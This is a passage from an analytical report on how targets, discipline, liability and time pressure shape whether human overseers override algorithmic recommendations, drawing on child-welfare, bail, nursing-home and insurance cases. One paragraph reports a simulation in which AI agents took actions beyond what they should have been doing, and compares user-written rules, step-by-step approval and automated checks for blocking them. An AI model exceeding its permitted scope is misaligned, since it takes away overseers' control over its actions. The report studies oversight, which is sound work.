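A technical fault made the software read some inputs as zero when the records held real values, so some families got the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and could see which labels were mistakes. Staff overrode the software more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and investigated only 57% of the cases that had the mandatory label by mistake.

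Staff did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these decisions. When staff investigated a family whose score was too low, the county went on to provide services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other families in the range.

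The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct information, so perhaps they judged the family on that basis. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff had this access and had learned the job before the tool existed, but they leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The county also deserves some credit for being open about the fault, because few organizations give researchers a set of known errors to work with.

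The one-third figure only roughly measures how often workers disagreed with the software. It misses disagreements in which a supervisor refused to let a worker drop a case, because the data would show an investigation. It may also include flagged cases that were turned away because caseloads were full, whether or not the flag was right. The county investigated around 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no staff for more. Still, a consent rule doesn't have to make overrides as rare as they were in Poland, where counsellors could change a profile on their own judgment and almost never did.

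### Generative AI and AI agents

Both of these tools were simple scoring systems of the 2010s. Generative AI produces text, such as a suggested reply to a customer, which a worker can often ignore without asking permission. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Service agents followed 22.8% of the suggestions that matched the customer's problem and 19.1% of those that didn't.

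The agents passed over roughly four suggestions in five, and a suggestion's relevance made little difference. Differences between agents mattered much more. When the researchers divided the agents into five groups by performance, the group at one end followed about 40% of relevant suggestions and 37% of irrelevant ones, while the group at the other end followed about 20% and 16%. Decisions took six to eight seconds on average. Because these agents rejected relevant suggestions almost as often as irrelevant ones, an 80% override rate in a hospital or benefits office would not by itself show that staff were exercising independent judgment.

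Some judges have also disregarded older software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in one American state, where a tool was supposed to inform judges about the risk of reoffending. The judges routinely ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some interviewees didn't know their courtroom was meant to be using it.

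AI agents raise a further difficulty because they carry out a series of actions. An overseer can approve each action or write rules in advance about what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared these arrangements in a simulation, using actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. People who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points fewer than an automated check by another AI model.

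Nobody's job depended on the outcome of this simulation, so fear of an employer can't explain the difference. If a company moved its staff from step-by-step approval to rules written in advance and then saw fewer interventions, it could not conclude from the drop that the staff had become more timid.

### Three ways to arrive at the same low rate

Suppose that a share *e* of a system's recommendations are wrong. The overseers notice a share *n* of these errors, and they act on a share *a* of the errors they notice. If they never override a correct recommendation, then

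override rate = *e* × *n* × *a*

A low override rate can therefore come from good software, from errors that nobody sees, or from errors that people see and let pass. In the imaginary benefits offices below, the software has made 1,000 recommendations and the staff have overridden ten.

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors the staff noticed | Overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
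| Office B | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Office C | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Offices A, B and C each have an override rate of 1%. This is no cause for concern in office A. However, staff in office B miss nine errors in ten, and staff in office C notice half the errors but keep quiet about forty of those they notice. In real offices, people also override correct recommendations, so an office with 1,000 recommendations could have a 1% rate even if all ten of its overrides were mistakes.

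Institutional standing includes time free from output pressure as well as protection from reprisal. A worker with 20 seconds a question will overlook things that she would catch in five minutes. Lack of time lowers *n*, while lack of protection mostly lowers *a*. If office B's staff miss errors because management rushes them, they lack standing, as office C's staff do, even though none of them fears reprisal.

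Allegheny is one of the few places where outsiders can learn something about *e*, because the researchers knew which scores were miscalculated. Some evidence also suggests that staff were often right to follow the tool. The share of investigations that ended without any services for the family fell from 63% before the county introduced the tool to 56% afterwards. Several things could have contributed to that fall, but it is hard to reconcile with staff following bad advice most of the time.

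No one can estimate *e* for Poland. The ministry had adjusted the scoring formula so that about 60% of people would land in profile II, and it had not estimated anyone's chances of finding a job. A profile was a way to ration help, so no later event comparable to a child's removal from home could prove it wrong. Many profiles were surely unsuitable for the person concerned, but no one can tell from the data how many.

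In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff said the profiling tool was useless for their everyday work. A high opinion of the tool is therefore unlikely to explain why counsellors accepted more than 99% of its classifications. But a counsellor can find a tool useless without thinking it is wrong, and she may have seen little point in correcting a profile when her office had few places on training schemes to offer anyway.

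### Errors that nobody notices

The usual explanation for unseen errors is automation bias, which researchers first studied closely in aircraft cockpits. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot stops scanning the instruments because the computer usually reports trouble. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice despite contradictory information, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient's history shows to be unnecessary. According to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on decision support, and their experience and confidence in their own judgment also matter.

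Other experiments have found the reverse, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may stop using it even when it is still more accurate than they are, and some will knowingly give up accuracy for a little control over the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task partly explains the conflict. Most evidence for automation bias comes from diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the correct answer. The evidence for aversion comes mostly from forecasts, such as how a student will do or whether a defendant will appear in court, where even an excellent model is often wrong and people see it fail.

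The evidence from government offices is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and then made their own decision. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was because the civil servants were still conscious of a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part.

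These results count against the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but they don't show that officials give advice the right weight. A benefits officer who accepted all advice from both would show no automation bias in this kind of experiment, yet she would still accept a claimant's wrong score.

Maryland's sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence based on a worksheet, and officials sometimes miscalculated it. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used these mistakes to measure how far a recommendation influences a judge, and found that wrong recommendations did change sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the study, judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly lenient, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Judges who simply didn't notice the mistakes would have followed both kinds, so these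 judges seem to have had views of their own and to have caught harsh errors better than lenient ones.

The Allegheny workers were also uneven, correcting scores that were too low across most of the range but scores that were too high mainly at the very top. They may have done this without any bias, because information that a child is in danger tends to be easier to notice in a call or a file than the absence of danger.

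How much an overseer can see also depends on what the deployer discloses. The Allegheny workers had the underlying records. Polish counsellors knew the answers they had entered, but the ministry treated the scoring rules as confidential until a court ruled otherwise in 2016. In *Poland*, a country report on automated decisions, Tarkowski writes that the labour offices had limited means of analysing and evaluating the process. A counsellor who felt that a profile didn't suit a jobseeker would have struggled to identify the mistake, yet she had to put her reasons in writing.

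### Errors that people notice and let pass

Researchers who want to find out whether people stay silent about errors they can see need to change the consequences of a decision while keeping the information the same. In an early laboratory study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who would have to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than the others.

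The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to account for, although this experiment is sometimes taken to mean simply that accountability makes people better overseers. The students had to answer for being wrong, whether they had followed the aid or ignored it. A Polish counsellor had to write a justification only if she changed a profile, so she had to account only for disagreeing. Accountability also probably made the students check more carefully. If it worked by reducing inattention, we can learn little from the experiment about people who already know that the advice is wrong.

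Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a case in which judges began receiving a recommendation while their information stayed almost the same. Judges in Kentucky decide whether a person under arrest must put up money to get out of jail before trial. They already had a prediction of whether the person would miss court or be arrested again, sorted into low, moderate and high risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation to set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation followed mechanically from the risk level, so it gave judges no new information about the defendant. If judges use algorithms only for information, it should have made no difference.

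The recommendation had a large effect on judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which carried no such recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Part of that increase came from the policy's requirement that judges consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, she finds that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk.

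She also looked at people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could see without a computer that they were low-risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright argues that the recommendation partly shielded judges from blame. The public will blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but a judge who followed an official recommendation can pass some of that blame to whoever designed it. She built a model in which recommendations make visible mistakes less damaging to judges, and its predictions match what happened.

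Albright has good evidence that recommendations affect judges' decisions apart from the information they contain, but weaker evidence of why, because her data cover what the judges decided and include no direct measure of blame. The judges might have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted from them, or found it convenient to have a default. Other economists have proposed that recommendations can change what decision-makers prefer. Albright says only that her results are consistent with reduced liability, which seems right.

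Immigration officials may have responded similarly. Albright cites a study by Hausman (2024) of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Elections offer another test of the effect of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of misconduct by defendants before trial barely changed.

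Judges presumably understand risk scores equally well before and after an election, so this looks like a response to pressure. But the algorithm's recommendations matched what voters probably wanted, and a judge who wants to look tough before an election will detain more high-risk defendants with or without software. The study would be better evidence that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame if, in the weeks before the vote, they had also followed recommendations to release people.

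Pressure can also make people rely on software less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied workers on an online job platform who classified images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers who knew that their evaluator would see how much they had relied on the AI accepted 14% fewer recommendations than the others. They seem to have worried about looking as if they couldn't think for themselves.

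Together with the bail studies, this experiment suggests that whether people follow a recommendation depends partly on what their audience will hold against them. Kentucky's judges could point to an official recommendation if a release went badly. The platform workers had an evaluator who might think less of them for relying on a machine. A nurse whose rating falls each time she disagrees with the software would probably follow it more than she otherwise would, but none of these studies measured that.

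### How much deference comes from a lack of standing?

We can't put a reliable percentage on how much of the counsellors' deference came from fear. Critics of human oversight often quote the Polish rate, and counsellors in the job centres do seem to have lacked standing. But they also had too little time, a secret formula, scrutiny from the ministry and, in some offices, a manager who didn't want changes. These conditions occurred together, and no office tried removing one to see what would happen. The log would have looked much the same whether fear accounted for a tenth of the deference or most of it.

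The Kentucky evidence gives the best measurement of any single influence, but it doesn't fit this question well. Liability could account for all of the 30 to 40% increase or only a small part of it. The judges could set whatever bail they thought right both before and after the change, so even people with full authority respond to how a recommendation benefits them. But judges, unlike most overseers, have no supervisor who can dismiss them for disagreeing with a risk score.

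The evidence rules out two simple explanations. People don't defer only because they fail to see errors, since adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had still made a difference. Partial authority doesn't always lead to deference either, since Allegheny's call workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's consent. The evidence therefore doesn't support a deployer that blames every missed error on automation bias or a union that blames every one on fear.

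The image-classification experiment comes closest to separating the causes, because each worker chose an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer afterward. The researcher could therefore tell when a worker had disagreed with the AI and then given way, and could also compare workers whose reliance was visible with workers whose reliance was not. The evidence does not include a version with the pressure reversed, in which the evaluator marks workers down for departing from the AI.

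A hospital could test, without much difficulty, whether rating nurses on how often they agree with software makes them defer to it. Nurses on every ward would record whether they thought a patient was fit to go home before seeing the software's recommendation. On half the wards, chosen at random, the hospital would stop rating nurses on their agreement. If nurses on the wards that kept the rating gave up their own view more often, the rating would have caused the extra deference. Recording a view first might make nurses more attentive than usual, but it would do so on both sets of wards.

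Green (2022) proposes that government agencies should have to produce empirical support for any form of human oversight before they adopt an algorithm. An experiment like this would be a fair example of such support. Until somebody runs one, a deployer with a low override rate can't tell whether it has office A, B or C.

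## How do targets, discipline and liability make overriding costly?

An overseer who wants to stay out of trouble has to be fairly sure the software is wrong before she overrides it. How sure she has to be depends on how much trouble each kind of mistake would bring her.

### The override threshold

Let *p* be the overseer's own estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. If she overrides a recommendation that was right, she faces a personal penalty *Ko*, such as a reprimand. If she follows one that was wrong, she faces a penalty *Kf*, which is often small because nobody may notice the error or trace it to her. Any override also takes time *t* for phone calls and paperwork, whether or not she was right.

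If she overrides, she can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *Ko* + *t*. If she follows the software, she can expect to lose *p* × *Kf*. An overseer who considers only her own position therefore overrides only if

*p* > (*Ko* + *t*) / (*Ko* + *Kf*)

The right-hand side is her override threshold. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from any workplace.

| | *Ko* | *Kf* | *t* | Threshold |
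| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relief | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Time relief only | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Protection only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Protection and time relief | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The discharge nurse has to be 92% sure that the software is wrong before she overrides it. Protecting her from punishment for honest mistakes lowers the threshold to 75%, and giving her time as well lowers it to 50%.

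Protection and time relief address different deterrents to overriding. A nurse incurs *Ko* only when she is mistaken, so protection helps most when she is in doubt. She incurs *t* on every override, even when she is right. If *t* is at least as large as *Kf*, the threshold is 1 or higher, and she will follow the software even when she is certain that it is wrong. Protection can't change that, because she is deterred by the time an override takes and not by fear of being mistaken.

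An adherence target works like *t*, though it looks like discipline, because an override lowers the discharge nurse's rating even when she was right. If each drop in her rating adds one unit to *t*, the threshold in the first row rises from 0.92 to 1. A promise not to punish nurses for *mistaken* overrides would not prevent these drops, so the hospital has to remove the target itself.

A hospital could also get more overrides by punishing nurses harder for following bad advice. If *Kf* rises from 2 to 10 in the first row, the threshold falls to 0.55. But the nurse then faces a heavy penalty for either mistake, and H. L. A. Hart's requirement of a fair opportunity to avoid punishment counts against this approach.

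The formula leaves out the patient's interests. If going home too soon would be nine times as bad for him as an unnecessary night on the ward, he is better off if the nurse overrides whenever *p* is above 0.1. Most nurses care about their patients and will sometimes override when *p* is well below the threshold that protects the nurses themselves, but they bear the consequences.

### UnitedHealth's 1% target

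The most detailed public evidence on an adherence target comes from naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home stays for American insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees about what happened after the purchase.

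naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions about, for example, how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software compares him with similar people in a database of six million past patients and produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date. Because the estimate reflects what happened to similar patients on average, it will be too short for many who are sicker than average. Past stays also depended on things other than medical need, such as whether people could afford to remain.

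Sometimes a prediction was hard to reconcile with the doctor's orders. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to stay off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted date, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying. She remained for nearly three months, and her bill came to almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should cover her treatment in full.

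In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a goal of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days to meet the goal. The 2023 total included short stays, some of which ended because the patient had gone back to hospital, so an early return to hospital could leave a case manager with a few extra days for other patients.

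This left case managers very little room to disagree with the software. One of them had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder and heart failure, whose stay the software estimated at 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, their stays would total 459 days, and a 1% margin would be less than five days. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days after the predicted discharge. Keeping one such patient would use up the margin for 1,600 predicted days, the total for about 94 patients with 17-day estimates.

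Former naviHealth employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the length-of-stay target. Supervisors asked why patients weren't ready to leave, and managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. We can't tell from her case how much the target mattered by itself. Ross and Herman interviewed three former employees for their report on the target, which is too few to establish how often naviHealth disciplined people over it.

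UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the software to deny care or encourages employees to do so. It said that physicians make all denials under Medicare's criteria and that it judges staff on many factors. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a case manager missed it. The company disputes what happened to people who missed the target, but even on its account, keeping patients longer could bring a case manager extra scrutiny.

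The target had a reasonable purpose, since some nursing homes have long kept patients more days than necessary and most people would rather be at home. One former case manager supported the software because patients who leave sooner run less risk of infection. But the target discouraged justified extensions as well as wasteful ones, because an extra day counted against it whether the patient was well enough to leave or still on an intravenous drip.

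### Authority without protection at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group later said in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve further days but may not deny them. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare covers a stay, she refers the case to a physician, known as a medical director. Coordinators also use nH Predict to help choose each patient's review dates, although the company says the schedule is ultimately up to their clinical judgment.

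On paper this is a good safeguard, because a nurse or therapist can keep a patient in care but only a doctor can end the payments. However, the length-of-stay target affected the one decision coordinators could make alone, which was to keep a patient in care. If the company's description is right, they had authority to override the software but no protection from the target when they did.

The former employees remembered having less authority than that. Lynch and the other case managers whom Ross and Herman interviewed said that most of their requests for more time failed. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were cutting off patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A case manager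 therefore had a strong reason not to request an extension, since the request could hurt her own numbers and still be denied.

### The lawsuit and the Senate's findings

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let two contract claims go ahead. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families allege that the software made them instead. No employee is suing, so the court won't have to decide whether naviHealth treated its case managers fairly.

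The lawsuit may still produce better evidence about how naviHealth treated them. *Order* (March 9, 2026), issued by a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The documents go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans used the software, so they could show whether the incentives changed when the plans adopted it. The public may have to wait to see them, since *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an account of the ruling by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the material will not be publicly available.

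A verdict is a long way off. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026, to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and required the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. These dates may slip, because on September 1 the magistrate judge extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later.

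*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The court cited this doubling when it ordered the company to produce its older records. But UnitedHealth's plans had used nH Predict since July 2019, so its introduction alone can't explain a rise that came after 2020. Insurers had also relaxed some approval rules early in the pandemic. And the figures mostly cover decisions about whether to admit patients, while the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed. The figures fit the former employees' description of a company that was becoming stricter, but they don't measure the target's effect.

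The 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the families' complaint, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, two of every 1,000 patients who lost coverage appealed and usually won, and nobody checked the other 998 cases. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a case manager had no reason to assume that nine in ten predictions were wrong. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

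### Caseloads, review times and quotas

An output target sets how much work someone must do, such as cases per day or minutes per call. It raises *t* even if the employer does not object to overrides, because checking a doubtful recommendation takes longer than accepting it. The advice-line nurses at Kaiser Permanente and the staff who checked Robodebt notices both worked under this kind of pressure.

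naviHealth's case managers also had to keep up with heavy caseloads. One with 27 patients had recently had 40 in a single week, and said it was impossible to process every case properly. Extending a stay meant gathering records and making an argument, and managers audited the paperwork. A case manager who spent the afternoon on one patient's extension fell behind on the others, as Lynch said she had. The length-of-stay and workload targets therefore made each other worse, since one penalized extra days and the other penalized the time it took to justify them.

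Physicians can face the same problem. Cigna, another large insurer, is defending a lawsuit over software called PxDx that picks out claims for denial. According to the complaint, as Potter summarizes it, Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. At that rate, a doctor who spent five minutes reading one file would take as long as a colleague who denied 300 claims. This is still an allegation, and a *Minute Order* (2026) from Judge Dale Drozd's court set October 15, 2026, as the plaintiffs' deadline to ask for class status.

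Pharmacists have persuaded some states to ban output targets. Large pharmacy chains used to measure how many prescriptions or vaccinations each pharmacist completed, and pharmacists complained that they had no time to check for errors. A pharmacist who gets a software warning about two drugs that interact badly may need to phone the prescriber before deciding what to do. Under a quota, she falls behind if she makes the call instead of dismissing the warning.

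California's ban on pharmacy quotas, Senate Bill 362, took effect in 2022. It prohibits chain pharmacies from measuring individual employees against a fixed number or formula for work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's license. Chains may still assess competence and quality of care, and they may track a store's revenue as long as they don't calculate it from what individual employees do. Ohio's pharmacy board later adopted a rule against quotas.

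These bans deal with only part of *t*. A pharmacist no longer has a quota to meet, but the law doesn't add staff, and a line of impatient customers can hurry her as much as a quota did. The bans also don't protect her if she stops a prescription wrongly. However, an inspector can enforce a quota ban without judging any clinical decision, because the inspector only has to find out whether the chain set a quota.

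### What nurses report about discipline

Most of the evidence that employers punish nurses for overriding software comes from nurses and their unions. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they were allowed to override it, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

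The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses who had bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. The survey is also mainly about authority, and a nurse who lacks permission to override may never have been in a position to be punished for it. Still, the last group suggests that the discharge nurse's consent rule is fairly common. Such a rule adds to *t* even when the supervisor always agrees, because asking for permission takes time.

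In another survey by the same union, in 2024, about two-thirds of nurses whose hospitals used software to score the severity of patients' illnesses said the scores didn't match their own assessments. Some of those nurses were surely wrong about their patients. But if disagreement is this frequent, even minor consequences for each override could add up quickly for a nurse who always acted on her own view.

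Testimony from California describes pressure more directly. Liz Ortega told Capitol Weekly that nurses and other health workers had reported being pushed to use AI more and more, and that their bosses expected them to follow its output. She made the same case to the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2026 while promoting her bill against reprisals, which the California Nurses Association co-sponsored. Ortega and the union both wanted the bill to pass, and they described a general expectation without saying how many nurses had lost pay, shifts or jobs. The hospitals' public objections were about the bill's breadth and its effect on accountability, so they don't answer that question either.

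Some clinicians routinely override AI without trouble. An emergency physician at Kaiser Permanente told Capitol Weekly about software that listens to consultations, drafts notes and suggests diagnoses. The physician often wanted to delete much of what it suggested, and regularly corrected the notes. Deleting a line takes seconds, and the physician mentioned no penalty for it. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that its clinicians freely correct AI, even if a nurse there needs a supervisor's consent to stop a discharge.

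Discipline may also be milder than dismissal and harder to count. At naviHealth, the talk of retraining implied that staff who disagreed with the software didn't understand their jobs. A manager could mean this kindly, and it may have been fair to some employees, but a nurse or therapist with years of experience is likely to hear it as a warning. That can change what she does next time even if there is no disciplinary record.

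### How jurors judge a clinician who overrides AI

Legal liability can raise either *Ko* or *Kf*, depending on whom jurors blame. In the United States, an insurer or employer usually pays the damages in a malpractice case, but the clinician must still go through the lawsuit, and a licensing board may look into the case. Two experiments tested how members of the public judge a doctor who received AI advice.

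*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a physician treating a patient. An AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every story. Participants judged whether the physician's decision had been reasonable.

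When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, partly because rejecting it also meant departing from normal medical practice. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Participants seem to have given some credit for doing what most doctors do and some for following the AI, and in this case the physician could do only one of the two.

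Both results give clinicians a reason to defer to the software. The first raises *Ko*, because overriding conventional advice looks bad if the patient is harmed. The second keeps *Kf* low, because following unusual advice that fails seems no riskier legally than overriding it. A doctor worried about lawsuits would have expected standard care to be the safe choice whatever the software recommended.

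In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and whose patient was suing. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, had an AI that also missed the problem, or had disagreed with an AI that found it. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

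| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct warning left the radiologist considerably worse off than having no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong helped very little. These results give radiologists much more reason to accept the AI's warnings than to rely on it when it finds nothing.

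The brain-bleed figures give a rough idea of how much liability matters. Suppose a radiologist cares only about losing a lawsuit, and both kinds of mistake are equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. Then *Ko* is proportional to 73, *Kf* to 50, and *t* is zero. The threshold is 73 / (73 + 50), or about 0.59, and the cancer figures give 0.55. Liability alone would make her somewhat too ready to defer, but much less so than the combined costs in the first example, which gave a threshold of 0.92.

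A radiologist is more likely to be sued for wrongly overruling a warning than for wrongly overruling an all-clear. A patient whose bleed she misses may die, while a patient she sends for an unnecessary scan loses an afternoon and has little reason to sue. Fear of liability may therefore make her less willing to dismiss warnings without discouraging her much from adding her own. The discharge nurse's override is like overruling an all-clear, because it keeps a patient in hospital. She is unlikely to be held liable for that, so her reluctance comes mainly from the hospital's rating and consent rule.

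Information about the software's errors can change how people judge an override. Some participants in the radiology study learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. When the radiologist had overruled a correct warning about a brain bleed, this information lowered the share of participants siding with the patient from 73% to 49%. For cancer, the share fell less, from 79% to 73%. A deployer that records how often its software is wrong and shares the figures with its staff could therefore make a reasonable override easier to defend.

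Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury. But clinicians react to what they think a jury would do, so a belief that overruling the computer would count against them in court can affect their decisions even if few of them ever go to trial.

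### Rating staff on their use of AI

Some employers now count the use of AI as part of performance. In November 2025, Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told employees that their 2026 reviews would consider "AI-driven impact". The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture, a consulting firm, was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider that use in promotion decisions.

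An employer sets an adherence target when it counts accepted suggestions or the share of finished work that the AI produced, because every rejection then lowers the score. Counting log-ins does not have this effect, since a consultant who discards an AI's analysis has logged in as often as one who copies it into a report. An employer that wants people to try new software can count the cases in which they consulted it, without counting what they decided.

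## How have dangerous industries given workers the power to stop, and has it worked?

Ships, nuclear plants, oil rigs and car factories all need someone to stop work when something goes wrong, even though stopping costs money. Their operators faced this problem long before any hospital rated nurses on whether they agreed with software. Their solutions differ in who may stop the work, whose consent that person needs, who may restart it and what protects the person who stopped it.

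### The ship's master

A merchant ship's captain, or master, works for a company that loses money whenever the ship waits out a storm. Under the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), no one, including the owner, the charterer and the operating company, may prevent or restrict a decision that the master judges necessary to keep people safe at sea and protect the marine environment. This rule, regulation 34-1 of chapter V, applies to vessels of every size, according to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025).

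The standard is the master's professional judgment, so an owner can't invalidate the decision by showing afterwards that the storm missed the route. Unlike the discharge nurse, the master can act without asking first, but may have to explain the decision later. For example, a ship may leave a mandatory shipping route for compelling reasons, but the reasons must go in the log.

The company also has to put the master's authority in writing. Under Section 5.2 of the *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993), adopted by the IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency, a company's safety manual should establish that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" for decisions on safety and pollution, as quoted by Marine Link, a shipping news site. The master may also ask the company for help, according to *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, a training guide for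 crews from the International Group of P&I Clubs, a group of shipowners' insurers.

Earlier IMO guidelines (1989) explained the reason for this arrangement. The master has the overriding responsibility for the ship, so the company should supply "all the necessary support and authority" to carry it out. This is a secondary duty, like the one a hospital owes the discharge nurse.

In heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous conditions, SOLAS requires a ship on automatic pilot to have a qualified helmsman available to take over the steering. The company has to provide enough crew for this, so it can't simply tell an officer who is busy with something else to watch the autopilot.

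Regulation 34-1 is weaker on reprisal. It forbids interference with a master's decision but contains no remedy for a master who loses the next contract because of it. An owner who says nothing during the voyage and then hires someone else hasn't obviously prevented or restricted the decision. Masters depend on employment law for protection against this, and that law varies by country.

### Quality staff at nuclear plants

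Quality staff at a nuclear plant check other people's work, such as whether a weld in a cooling pipe is sound. Finding a bad weld can delay a project, which may displease a manager who is already behind schedule.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now enforces a US rule from 1970 on the position of quality staff. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the rule as amended in March 2026. Criterion I requires that quality staff have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

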